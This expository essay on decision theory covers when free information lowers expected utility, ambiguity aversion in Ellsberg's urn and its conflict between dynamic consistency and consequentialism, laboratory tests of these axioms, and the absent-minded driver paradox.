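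Information can leave a person worse off even when nobody charges for it. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography but would prefer the biography if he knew who the villain was. He has good reason not to look at a plot summary, because it would spoil the novel.

In another of Schwarz's cases, the agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this offer into account. An evidential decision theorist who looks will take both boxes whatever she sees, so looking is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty. If she does not look, she will take only the opaque box and expect about $990,000. She should therefore refuse the free look. Pettigrew reports a more general theorem by Michael Nielsen. Among theories that value an act by supposing that the agent performs it, only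 a certain family of causal theories never assigns free information a negative value.

### What the agreement depends on

The term-by-term argument relies on several conditions, and each can fail.

1. Value adds up across events. Some agents who dislike unknown probabilities do not value rules in this way, just as a government that cared about equality between states could not set each state's taxes separately.
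2. What the agent would do after one piece of news affects neither her payoffs after another nor the probability of the news. The sponsor's bonus violated this condition.
3. The things she might learn form a partition, and she conditionalizes on the one she learns.
4. She remembers her plan, or at least the probabilities and payoffs from which she could work it out again.
5. Her tastes stay the same.
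6. She foresaw every contingency. A plan has no entry for news that nobody thought of.

Failing to conditionalize does harm only when it changes an act. Suppose the prospector always moves only halfway to the probability her evidence supports. After a negative test, she assigns oil a probability of about 0.19 instead of 0.09. Drilling is worthwhile only above 0.29, so she still doesn't drill. But if a dry well lost her only $20 million, drilling would be worthwhile above 0.17, and she would drill after a negative test. Beforehand, she would pay up to $6.6 million to prevent this. Pettigrew reports that Peter Brown proved in 1976 that when evidence comes as a partition, no policy for revising probabilities has a higher expected utility, as the earlier self calculates it, than conditionalization.

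Evidence can also be uncertain, as when someone glimpses a cloth in poor light and becomes 70% sure that it is green. Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for such cases, and Graves (1989) extended Good's theorem to it in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*.

The agent must conditionalize on everything she learns, including which choice she turns out to face. If a rival offers the prospector a second field at a low price, the offer may be evidence that the field is dry. Pettigrew shows that Good's theorem still holds when the agent is uncertain which decision she will face if she takes account of such evidence, but can fail if she does not.

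Constancy of taste requires more than valuing money the same way over time, because an agent's ranking of two acts might also depend on what else she could have chosen. Hayashi considers someone who minimises her greatest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what she gets and the most she could have got in the same state. There are two states. Act f pays 2 in both, g pays 4 in the first and 1 in the second, and h pays −1 and 5. With all three available, the greatest regrets are 3 for f, 4 for g and 5 for h, so she plans on f. If she then discards h, the greatest regrets become 2 for f and 1 for g, so she chooses g. She has abandoned her plan although she has learned nothing and values money as before. Hayashi proves that full dynamic consistency rules out any such dependence on the available options.

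### Evidence that overlaps

Pettigrew gives a simple example of true, free information that lowers expected utility. A man's pocket contains a handkerchief that is rose, teal or ochre, and you think the three colours equally likely. You may ask him about it before deciding whether to accept a gamble. You know in advance how he will answer.

| Colour | His answer | Result of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
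| Rose | "Rose or teal" | −$2 |
| Teal | "Rose or teal" | +$3 |
| Ochre | "Teal or ochre" | −$2 |

If you do not ask, the gamble is worth −$2/3 + $3/3 − $2/3, or about −33¢, so you decline it and get nothing. If you ask and conditionalize on his answer, you are left with two colours, one of them teal, each with probability 1/2. The gamble then looks worth 50¢, so you accept it whatever he says. Before you ask, you can therefore foresee that asking would lead you to accept a gamble you currently value at about −33¢.

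The formula for V fails here because the two answers overlap. Each has probability 2/3 of being true, so the weights add up to 4/3. The formula gives "accept after either answer" a value of 2/3 × 50¢ + 2/3 × 50¢, or about 67¢, which is $1 too high because it counts the $3 prize for teal twice.

You would do better to conditionalize on the fact that he gave the answer he did. He says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre, so you should decline the gamble if you hear that and accept it if you hear "rose or teal". This rule is worth about 33¢. An earlier self who expects you to take his words at face value would pay up to 67¢ to bind you to the rule. According to Pettigrew, Miriam Schoenfield proved in 2017 that conditionalizing on having received one's evidence is always the policy with the highest expected utility, whether or not the possible pieces of evidence overlap.

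Overlap does not always make information harmful. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, first circulated in 1989) identifies three conditions that together guarantee that more information never hurts. The agent must never rule out the truth. If she knows something, she must also know it in every state she considers possible. And whenever two of her possible bodies of evidence overlap, one must contain the other. If any condition fails, she would do better with less information in some decision. The handkerchief answers violate the last two conditions.

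One of Geanakoplos's examples satisfies all three conditions without forming a partition. If the ozone layer is disintegrating, gamma rays alert a scientist. If it is intact, there are no rays, but she does not notice their absence and remains in doubt. Suppose she gives each possibility probability 1/2 and can bet that the layer is disintegrating, winning $1 if it is and losing $2 if it is not. If she could not detect the rays, she would decline the bet. Because she can, she bets only when she is sure to win, and her expected gain is 50¢.

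The plan and the later choice can still disagree when the information does no harm. Suppose the scientist would lose only 50¢ on a losing bet. She would then bet when in doubt, and so in both states, with an expected gain of 25¢, the same as without the rays. Her best rule is still to bet only when the rays alert her, which is worth 50¢. Her earlier self would therefore pay up to 25¢ to bind her to that rule.

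Whether the earlier self should let her later self choose depends on her probabilities as well as on the structure of the evidence. Pettigrew describes an exact condition for this, formulated by Kevin Dorst and colleagues, who call it Total Trust. For any quantity and any threshold, if the earlier self supposes that her later self will estimate the quantity at or above the threshold, her own estimate on that supposition must be at or above it too. The handkerchief case violates Total Trust because you know beforehand that you will come to value the gamble at 50¢, yet you still value it at −33¢.

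Simon Huttegger, developing an idea of Brian Skyrms's, has proposed that a change in probabilities counts as genuine learning only if the agent would always prefer to undergo it before choosing. This criterion excludes the effects of a hallucinogenic drug or a blow to the head. Pettigrew worries that it also excludes some real learning, such as learning from a look at an unmarked clock.

The clock comes from Timothy Williamson. In Ahmed and Salow's version, its single hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered from 0 to 59, but the dial is unmarked. You can judge the hand's position only to within one place. If it points at 52, your evidence is that it points at 51, 52 or 53. Two of these are odd, so you become two-thirds confident that the position is odd when it is in fact even. If the hand points at an odd number, you become two-thirds confident that the position is even. Suppose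 that bets on "odd" and "even" cost 60¢ each and pay $1. You will buy neither if you don't look, but if you look, you will buy the wrong one and lose 60¢ for certain.

Ahmed and Salow conclude that you can have the evidence "51, 52 or 53" without knowing that you have it. You receive it only when the hand points at 52, so knowing that you had it would let you work out the hand's exact position, which you can't learn from a glance at the dial. This is their answer to the objection that you should conditionalize on having received the evidence. They concede that people may be much more confident of the middle position than of its neighbours, in which case looking would help. But if each neighbour gets more than a quarter of your confidence, some price for the bets will still produce a sure loss.

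Geanakoplos noticed that agents can learn from their own inclinations. If you know how the clock works and find that you want to bet on "odd", you can infer that the hand is at an even number. Ahmed and Salow describe a variant that blocks this inference. When the hand points at an odd number, you see it for imperceptibly longer, which lets you identify its position exactly. You will then favour "odd" wherever the hand points, so you can't infer anything from your inclination. Before you look, the bet is equally likely to win 40¢ or lose 60¢, so you expect to lose 10¢ by looking.

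In the original clock case, how much your earlier self would pay to bind you depends on which rules you could follow. If you can follow only rules that don't require you to identify your evidence, the best one is to buy neither bet, and your earlier self would pay up to 60¢ to bind you to it. If you can also follow a rule such as "bet on even when the evidence is 51, 52 or 53", you could win 40¢ every time, and your earlier self would pay up to $1. Philosophers disagree about whether you could follow such a rule without knowing what your evidence is. Pettigrew notes that the same doubt applies to ordinary conditionalization, which also requires you to respond to the evidence you have.

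## What if the agent dislikes unknown probabilities?

For people who dislike unknown probabilities, the value of a conditional decision often isn't the sum of separate values for each piece of news they might receive, so they can depart from their plans even when the other conditions for agreement hold.

The standard example comes from a 1961 article by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are green or blue in an unknown proportion. A bettor wins $10 if a ball drawn from the urn matches the colour or colours they bet on. In many experiments, most people prefer betting on red to betting on green, but prefer betting on "green or blue" to betting on "red or blue". Each time they choose the bet with a known chance of winning, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "green or blue". Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

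No single assignment of probabilities can explain both choices. Preferring red to green implies that red is more probable than green. Preferring "green or blue" to "red or blue" implies the opposite, because blue adds the same probability to both bets.

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for maxmin expected utility, a rule that does explain them. The agent has a set of probability functions, called priors, instead of one. She calculates each act's expected utility under every prior and ranks acts by their lowest result. Suppose a bettor follows this rule, treats every number of green balls from 0 to 60 as possible, and values every extra dollar equally.

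### A bet that loses its insurance

In another version of the problem, someone tells the bettor after the draw whether the ball is blue. If it is, she wins $10. Otherwise, she must bet on red or green, and wins $10 if she is right. Planning to bet on red if the ball is not blue pays the same as the bet on "red or blue", and planning to bet on green pays the same as the bet on "green or blue".

| Bet | Red ball | Green ball | Blue ball | Worst-case value beforehand | Worst-case value after "not blue" |
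|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $10 | $0 | $0 | $10/3 | $10/3 |
| Green | $0 | $10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Red or blue | $10 | $0 | $10 | $10/3 | $10/3 |
| Green or blue | $0 | $10 | $10 | $20/3 | $0 |

Beforehand, "green or blue" wins with 60 of the 90 balls whatever the proportion of green to blue, so it is worth $20/3. "Red or blue" wins with only 30 balls if none are blue, so it is worth $10/3. She therefore plans to bet on green if the ball is not blue.

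She learns that the ball is not blue and conditionalizes every prior on that. If the urn has G green balls, the probability of red is then 30/(30 + G), which is 1 if there are no green balls and 1/3 if there are 60. A bet on red is worth $10/3 in the worst case, while a bet on green is worth nothing, because there may be no green balls. She therefore bets on red. Her earlier self values the plan at $20/3 and her actual behaviour at $10/3, so binding herself to the plan is worth $10/3 to her, a third of the prize.

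The plan looked good beforehand because blue protected her against a shortage of green balls, since fewer green balls means more blue ones. Once she learns that the ball is not blue, she loses that protection. The worst prior for a bet on green after "not blue" is the one in which the urn has no green balls, but that prior doesn't lower the value of the plan as a whole. We therefore can't find the plan's value by taking the worst case after each announcement and adding up the results.

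The conflict can arise without extreme pessimism. Suppose she is sure that the urn has between 20 and 40 green balls. Beforehand, "green or blue" is still worth about $6.67, against $5.56 for "red or blue". After she learns that the ball is not blue, red is worth about $4.29 and green $4. She still changes her mind, though the most she would pay beforehand to bind herself falls to about $1.11.

A trader could exploit the original bettor. She starts with the bet on "red or blue", and the trader offers to swap it for "green or blue" for $3. She accepts, because she values the difference at $10/3. If the ball turns out not to be blue, the trader offers to change her bet from green back to red for another $3. She accepts again, which leaves her with her original bet and $6 poorer. If the ball is blue, she wins the $10 she would have won anyway, but she has paid the trader $3. Unlike the concert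 organiser, whose change of mind depended on the forecast, this bettor changes her mind in a predictable direction whenever she still has a choice to make.

Revising the priors differently would only move the reversal to another problem. Under maximum-likelihood updating, also proposed by Gilboa and Schmeidler, the agent keeps only the priors that gave the highest probability to what happened. "Not blue" was most probable if all 60 unknown balls were green, so she now gives green probability 2/3 and bets on it, as planned. But if a blue ball had paid nothing, she would have planned to bet on red, because red was worth $10/3 beforehand and green was worth nothing. This rule would then have made her switch to green. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) observe in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* that every rule in the earlier literature on updating such preferences leads to a reversal in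 at least one of these two problems.

### From two axioms to expected utility

No rule that satisfies consequentialism can avoid the reversal. To be dynamically consistent, someone with Ellsberg's preferences must favour red after learning "not blue" if blue would have paid nothing, and green if blue would have paid $10. But under consequentialism, what blue would have paid is irrelevant once blue is ruled out, so she must favour the same colour in both cases.

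The general argument uses the sure-thing principle, which is central to Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms for expected utility. Under this principle, if two acts have the same payoffs outside some event, changing those shared payoffs identically for both acts should not change which act the agent prefers. Ellsberg's bettors violate it, because raising the payoff on blue from $0 to $10 for both bets reverses their preference between red and green.

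The sure-thing principle can be derived from the dynamic axioms. Suppose two acts f and g differ only within an event E, and let f′ and g′ be the same acts with some other shared payoff outside E. Suppose also that the agent prefers f to g beforehand. By dynamic consistency, she still prefers f to g after learning E. By consequentialism and conditional preference, payoffs outside E no longer matter to her, so she also prefers f′ to g′. Dynamic consistency also applies in the other direction, so she must have preferred f′ to g′ beforehand. If the axioms hold for every event, so does the sure-thing principle, and adding Savage's other axioms gives expected utility with a single probability function.

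Conditionalization follows too. Before she learns E, an expected-utility maximiser compares f and g by summing P(s) × u(f(s)) and P(s) × u(g(s)) over the states s in E, since f and g agree outside E. Dynamic consistency requires the same ranking afterwards. If she still maximises expected utility with the same u, her new probabilities within E must be proportional to the old ones.

Ghirardato (2002) proved a result of this kind in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*. According to *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020), he worked in Savage's framework but replaced the sure-thing principle with dynamic axioms. He also used a more intuitive version of Savage's third axiom, which relates preferences among prizes to preferences among acts. Together, the axioms imply that the agent maximizes expected utility and updates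 by conditionalization.

Epstein and Le Breton's *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian* (1993) had also dropped the sure-thing principle from Savage's axioms and added dynamic consistency. According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, Epstein and Le Breton derived probabilistic sophistication, which is weaker than expected utility. A probabilistically sophisticated agent bases her choices on a single probability function but may combine probabilities and payoffs in a way other than expected utility, for example by giving extra weight to certainty. Even this weaker condition excludes Ellsberg's preferences.

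The results also have limits. *Inertial Updating* (2023) notes that dynamic consistency does not constrain beliefs after news that had probability zero. *Conservative Updating* (2021) describes Ghirardato's result as showing that the two axioms are necessary and sufficient for conditionalization if we assume from the start that the agent maximises expected utility before and after every event. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, points out that the standard argument also needs an assumption called reduction, under which the agent values a plan only by the payoff it gives in each state, regardless of the order in which she learns things.

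Anyone who wants to keep Ellsberg's preferences must therefore give something up. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) quote Siniscalchi's earlier remark that a modeller can have any two of three things (full generality about ambiguity attitudes, consequentialism and dynamic consistency) or "a little bit of each".

### Foreseeing the reversal

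Siniscalchi keeps consequentialism and lets the agent plan around her later self, as Strotz's sophisticated consumer does. Suppose the bettor can start by choosing a safe option that pays $10 if the ball is blue and $5 otherwise. This option is worth $5 in the worst case, when there are no blue balls. Waiting and then betting on green would be worth $20/3, but she knows she would bet on red, so waiting is worth only $10/3. She therefore takes the safe option. An expected-utility maximiser would never strictly prefer it, since she could do at least as well by waiting and betting on whichever of red and green she thought more probable.

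Siniscalchi shows that we can describe the bettor's foresight using only her initial preferences among decision problems, without dividing her into a series of individuals, as Strotz did. She prefers a problem that later offers only green to one that later offers only red. If she is indifferent between a problem that later offers both and one that later offers only red, she evidently expects to choose red.

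This approach protects her from the trader, because she will refuse the first exchange if she foresees the second. But she has to settle for $5, even though a plan worth $20/3 is available and only her own later preference prevents her from carrying it out.

She may also refuse free information. Suppose she can bet on "green or blue" at once, or wait for the announcement and then choose between red and green, winning on blue either way. Betting at once is worth $20/3 and waiting is worth $10/3, so she would pay up to $10/3 not to hear the announcement. Good's theorem does not apply to her, because its proof adds up values across the possible announcements. Siniscalchi thinks she refuses because she wants to limit her own later options. On this view, she would have no reason to avoid the announcement if someone else had already fixed her bet.

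### Letting the plan shape later preferences

Hanany and Klibanoff keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. Their agent conditionalizes only some of her priors, and which ones depends on her earlier choice and the options she had then. If blue would have paid $10, the bettor could keep only the priors on which the urn has at least 30 green balls. After she learns "not blue", the lowest expected payoff is $5 for green and $10/3 for red, so she bets on green as planned. If blue would have paid nothing, she could keep only the priors with at most 30 green balls. The lowest expected payoff is then $5 for red and nothing for green, so she bets on red.

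In this example she could avoid the dependence by keeping one prior in both cases, the one with 30 green balls. Hanany and Klibanoff show that adding an option can rule this out. Suppose that after "not blue" she can also take $6 for certain. Her best plan beforehand is still to bet on red if blue pays nothing and on green if blue pays $10. But for red to be at least as good as the $6 later on, she must keep only priors with 20 green balls or fewer, while for green to be as good, she must keep only priors with 45 or more.

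In both cases, therefore, the bettor hears the same announcement about the same urn and faces the same three options, but she acts as though there were few green balls in one case and many in the other. The only difference is a payment on blue that she knows she will not receive. Savochkin and colleagues compare this dependence to a framing effect, in which irrelevant details of how someone presents a problem influence the decision.

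Hanany and Klibanoff reply, following Mark Machina, that the payment always mattered to an ambiguity-averse agent because it affected how she ranked red and green beforehand, and dynamic consistency requires her to keep to that ranking later. They also place their approach in the spirit of McClennen, who thinks earlier choices can properly influence later ones. Their reply seems to describe fairly what dynamic consistency requires of her, but it doesn't give her a reason to care about the payment once she knows the ball is not blue. The advantage of their approach is that she gets the $20/3 her plan was worth, the trader gets nothing, and she has no reason to avoid the announcement.

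### Restricting what the agent can learn

The general theorems require the axioms to hold for every event, but an agent usually expects to learn the answer to some particular question. In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider worked out when a maxmin agent can satisfy both axioms for a single, fixed question: her set of priors must be "rectangular". Hanany and Klibanoff later explained in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* that Epstein and Schneider had to limit the events the agent could learn to keep her preferences from reducing to expected utility.

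Suppose the agent will learn whether E₁ or E₂ is true. Savochkin and colleagues state the condition as

M = {αμ₁ + (1 − α)μ₂ : α lies in an interval, μ₁ in M₁, μ₂ in M₂},

where α is the probability of E₁, and M₁ and M₂ are the sets of conditional probabilities she might have after learning E₁ or E₂. The set is rectangular if it contains every combination of a possible α with a possible μ₁ and a possible μ₂. The worst case after one answer then has no bearing on the worst case after the other, and the agent can once again choose the best act for each answer separately.

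The bettor's priors are rectangular if the announcement is about whether the ball is red, because every prior gives red a probability of 1/3 and the remaining 2/3 can be split freely between green and blue. For Choquet expected utility, another family of ambiguity-averse preferences, Dominiak and Lefort (2009) prove in *Unambiguous Events and Dynamic Choquet Preferences* that a consequentialist agent is dynamically consistent if and only if the events she can learn are unambiguous in a precise sense. Learning whether the ball is red satisfies this condition in Ellsberg's urn.

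Her priors are not rectangular if the announcement is about blue. The probability of "not blue" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability of red given "not blue". But the two can't vary independently, because more green balls make "not blue" more probable and red less probable given "not blue". To make the set rectangular, she would have to add every other combination of the two probabilities. Multiplying the two lowest gives red an overall probability of 1/9, and multiplying the two highest gives 1. Both results contradict her knowledge that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red.

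With these additional priors, "green or blue" is worth nothing beforehand and "red or blue" is worth $10/3. The bettor now plans to bet on red and will do so, but she has become consistent by giving up the preference the theory was supposed to accommodate. Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2017) note the general problem in *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information*, where they say that rectangularity may lead agents to use priors outside their objective information.

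She could try to find a smaller rectangular set on which red always has probability 1/3. Then the probability of "not blue" multiplied by the probability of red given "not blue" would have to equal 1/3 for every combination of the two. This is possible only if both probabilities are fixed, which leaves her with a single prior and no ambiguity. So for this urn and this announcement, a maxmin bettor cannot satisfy both axioms while respecting the known number of red balls and remaining ambiguity averse.

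The same difficulty arises in the smooth ambiguity model, where the agent takes a kind of weighted average over priors instead of looking only at the worst. Savochkin and colleagues studied announcements with two possible answers, each leaving at least two states open. They found that, under some technical assumptions, both axioms hold only if there is no ambiguity about which answer the agent will get, there is no ambiguity about what follows each answer, or her ambiguity aversion has a special mathematical form and her beliefs meet a further condition.

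Another way to keep both axioms is to drop reduction, as *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) notes. The bettor could work out what a plan will be worth after each announcement, then use those values to work out what it is worth now. Betting on green is worth nothing after "not blue" and $10 after "blue". In the worst case "not blue" is certain, so the plan is worth nothing. With no announcement, a bet with the same payoffs would be worth $20/3. For an agent who reasons this way, the bet would lose all its value merely because she was going to be told something partway through, even if she could no longer change it.

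One could also stop requiring the bettor to rank every pair of acts. In Truman Bewley's model, an agent prefers one act to another only if it is better on every prior. She has no preference between "green or blue" and "red or blue", because which is better depends on the number of green balls. She also has no preference between green and red after learning "not blue". According to *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019), such preferences can satisfy both axioms when the agent conditionalizes every prior. But she no longer has Ellsberg's preferences, and the theory does not determine which bet she will choose.

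### Redescribing what the agent expects to learn

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that economists have applied dynamic consistency to the wrong plans. His example is an investor in a company that is testing a new drug. She has good evidence that the drug has a 1/3 probability of performing regularly, but no further information on whether it will instead perform well or badly. Regular, good and bad performance correspond to red, green and blue. After the trials, the company tells her only that the performance is not bad.

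The usual argument assumes she had planned for exactly two reports, "bad" and "not bad". But she might have expected the company to disclose everything, to say whether the performance was good, or to say nothing. If she thought it might say nothing, her initial choice covered that possibility too. She might then favour one investment after "not bad" and the other after silence. Her initial preference agrees with one of these, and Hill argues that dynamic consistency requires no more than this.

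This is a good point about the investor, because nobody told her what the company would report. It is less helpful for the bettor, who knows that she will hear whether the ball is blue. Hill proves that an agent who expects only this announcement, and who is dynamically consistent in his sense, must have priors that satisfy his equivalent of rectangularity. If she has Ellsberg's preferences, he infers that she is not planning for that announcement alone. So once she does plan for it alone, she must, as under Epstein and Schneider's proposal, either accept priors that conflict with the known number of red balls or give up her ambiguity aversion.

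Hill applies the same idea to free information. He argues that an ambiguity-averse agent will refuse information only if accepting it means losing other information she expected to get, in which case it is not really free. Again, this depends on what the agent expected to learn, and someone who watches the bettor refuse an announcement may have no independent way to find that out.

### Rejecting ambiguity aversion

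Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein were more sceptical. In 2009 they argued, as Savochkin and colleagues report, that there is a tension between the idea of ambiguity and several natural requirements on dynamic choice. One of their complaints, as Galanis summarises it, is that aversion to information is an unappealing feature in a theory of how people ought to choose. On this view, we should conclude that the bettor's initial preferences were mistaken rather than look for a better way of updating her priors.

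If she gives green and blue equal probability, every conflict disappears. Red and green are each worth $10/3 before the announcement and $5 after it, so she has no reason to bind herself or avoid the announcement. But she must then be indifferent between a bet with a known chance of 1/3 and a bet whose chance could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Many people do not think it is a mistake to treat these bets differently, and the dynamic argument does not explain why it would be one when there is only one choice to make and nothing to learn.

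Galanis offers a partial defence of ambiguity aversion. He calls information weakly valuable if, before receiving it, the agent likes some mixture of what she would get with it and what she would get without it at least as much as going without it. He shows that ambiguity-averse preferences can meet this weaker standard, but the bettor's do not. If she mixes the payoffs of "red or blue" and "green or blue", giving weight a to the bet she would make after the announcement, the mixture is worth $20/3 − a × $10/3, so any positive a makes her worse off by her initial standards.

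### What people do in the laboratory

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested which of the two axioms people follow. They recruited 171 people at Erasmus University Rotterdam in March 2018. Fourteen of them chose the contents of the bags of cards used in the experiment, and the other 157 made the bets, which paid €10.

The experimenters first measured ambiguity aversion with a bag of 100 cards, of which 33 were red and 67 were blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. They counted someone as ambiguity averse if she bet on red when choosing one colour and on "blue and yellow" when choosing two. Betting on red reduced expected winnings by about 5 cents, because there was one more blue or yellow card than twice the number of red cards. Fifty-one participants were ambiguity averse, 66 were neutral, and the remaining 40 were ambiguity seeking or gave mixed answers.

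The second bag held 200 numbered cards, with the same mix of colours among the odd cards as among the even ones. Participants chose one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even. By choosing blue for odd and yellow for even, they could guarantee 67 winning cards out of 200, whatever the proportion of blue to yellow. They then learned whether the card was odd or even and chose a colour again. The news made the chance of winning with the original pair of choices unknown, just as "not blue" does for the bettor. Participants who kept their original colour satisfied dynamic consistency, and those who chose as they had with the first bag, where there was no earlier stage, satisfied consequentialism.

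Of all participants, 66% satisfied dynamic consistency and 73% satisfied consequentialism. Among ambiguity-averse participants, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. Among ambiguity-neutral participants, 21% violated dynamic consistency, 21% violated consequentialism, and about two thirds satisfied both.

These figures probably overstate how often ambiguity-averse people stick to a plan. Nineteen of the 51 satisfied both axioms, but 18 of those had bet on red for both odd and even cards, which gave them 66 winning cards instead of 67 and no insurance that they could lose after the news. The 22 ambiguity-averse participants who did insure themselves, by combining blue and yellow, are the most informative. Seventeen of them (77%) switched to red after the news, and four (18%) kept their original colour.

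An earlier experiment, published by Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort in 2012, had similar results, although its participants only imagined receiving the news. Bleichrodt and colleagues report that 73% of those participants satisfied consequentialism and 32% satisfied dynamic consistency. The Rotterdam figure for dynamic consistency falls to 39% if people who bet on red both times do not count as consistent.

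The Rotterdam test of consequentialism assumes that participants regarded the two bags as equivalent, and mistakes cost them only about 5 cents. More importantly, they did not know when they first chose that they would receive news and choose again. The experiment therefore shows that ambiguity-averse people tend to change their bets when they lose their insurance, but not how many would have foreseen this and avoided the situation, or how many would have kept to a plan they had made for it.

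## Can a plan fail when nothing new is learned?

The ambiguity-averse bettor changed her mind after an announcement, but an agent with a poor memory can be tempted to abandon a plan without hearing any news, just by reaching a place he was certain to reach. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) described such an agent, the absent-minded driver, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. *Games and Economic Behavior* published their paper in the same volume as a symposium of replies.

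### The drive home

A man sitting in a bar plans his drive home. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all this at the bar, and he has no notes or other way to keep count.

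When he has to act, he will know only that he is at an intersection, so his conditional decision has a single entry. If he can't randomise, he has two rules to choose from. "Exit" takes him off the highway at the first intersection, for a payoff of 0, and "continue" takes him to the motel, for a payoff of 1, so he plans to continue.

When he reaches an intersection, he reasons that his plan takes him past both, so he gives probability 1/2 to being at each. Exiting now looks worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4, or 2, while continuing is worth 1, so he would like to exit. But if he is a driver who exits, he can't have passed an intersection already, so he must be at the first one, where he should continue, and this returns him to his original plan.

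Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict here between two principles. The first is that an agent who has chosen the best plan need not reconsider it unless his information or preferences change. The second is that he should always maximise his expected payoff given his current beliefs. The driver's preferences are constant, unlike those of Strotz's consumer, and he knew at the bar that he would reach an intersection.

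He can do better with a biased coin that he tosses at every intersection. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the rule is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A single toss at the bar to choose between "exit" and "continue" would not help, because it would only average 0 and 1. Isbell showed in 1957 that randomising at the point of choice can beat every definite rule only if the agent may face the same choice twice without knowing it. Piccione and Rubinstein call this condition absent-mindedness.

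The coin does not remove the conflict. A driver who follows the plan always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times in three. Piccione and Rubinstein set his beliefs equal to the long-run proportions of visits, so he gives the first intersection probability 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6. Now let α be his probability of being at the first intersection, and suppose he considers resetting p for this intersection and any later one. He expects

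α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = (7α − 3)/6α, or at p = 0 if that figure is negative. With α = 0.6, he wants to continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. Resetting looks worth 1.8, and keeping to the plan looks worth 1.6.

Calculated at the bar, the expected payoff from continuing with probability 1/3 at each intersection is only 1. A driver who expected to switch to this rule would therefore pay up to 1/3 beforehand to bind himself to the original plan.

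### Controlling one act at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one intersection can decide only what to do there, since he makes the decision at the other intersection when he is there. He also knows that the same reasoning applies at both. He should therefore take his behaviour at the other intersection as fixed and ask only whether to exit or continue now. Piccione and Rubinstein had described this approach in their paper, after discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson, but did not endorse it.

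Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, for an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4, or 1.6. If he continues from the first intersection, he reaches the second, where he has a 2/3 chance of ending up at the motel and a 1/3 chance of getting home, worth 2 on average. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6. Since he is indifferent between exiting and continuing, he has no reason to abandon his plan to let the coin decide.

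The two figures match for a general reason. Suppose the driver continues with probability p at every intersection. Continuing is better than exiting by 4 − 3p at the first intersection and worse by 3 at the second. He reaches the second with probability p, so his beliefs weight the two differences in the ratio 1 to p. With weights 1 and p, the sum is (4 − 3p) − 3p, or 4 − 6p. This is also the rate at which the rule's value at the bar, 4p − 3p², changes as p increases. The rate is zero at p = 2/3, where the driver is indifferent between continuing and exiting and the rule's value at the bar is highest.

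The reply depends on the coin, though. Without it, the plan is to continue, and a driver who takes "continue" as fixed at the other intersection still expects 2 from exiting and 1 from continuing. If he plans to exit instead, he knows that he is at the first intersection, and he can get 4 by continuing once and exiting at the second. So he would want to depart from either plan, even if he controls only one act.

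According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Aumann and colleagues expected general agreement that the case without randomising is not particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein think it shows the paradox in its strongest form. As they point out, rationality concerns choice from a given set of options, and that set need not include a random device. This seems right. The driver without a coin has a best plan, worth 1, and thinking about one act at a time still leads him to abandon it. If it led him to exit, he would get 0, so at the bar he would pay up to 1 to bind himself to the plan.

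### Other limits on replanning

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, reaches the plan's answer by redescribing the problem. As Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) explain in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, he replaces the driver with two agents who choose independently on the driver's behalf, each taking the other's behaviour as given. Each agent is equally likely to act first, and neither acts twice. If both must follow the same rule, the only equilibrium is to continue with probability 2/3.

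In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the agent who continues acts first and the other then takes the driver home, so the expected payoff is 2. The driver can't use this arrangement because he has no way to know at an intersection which agent to be. Responding to the symposium in *The Absent-Minded Driver’s Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) doubt that anyone would perceive the trip as Gilboa describes it. They also object that his description excludes by definition the possibility that the driver controls a later act.

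Joseph Halpern's contribution to the symposium allows the driver to replan only the first time he reaches an intersection, so when he considers a change, he assumes he is at the first one. Setting α = 1 in the formula for resetting the rule then gives p = 2/3, as planned. This assumption could be justified on the grounds that a driver who wanted to change his plan would have done so at the earliest opportunity, so his wanting to change it now shows he is at the first intersection. But Piccione and Rubinstein ask why he should infer something from wanting to change the plan and nothing from being content with it. If he is content, he could well be at the second intersection.

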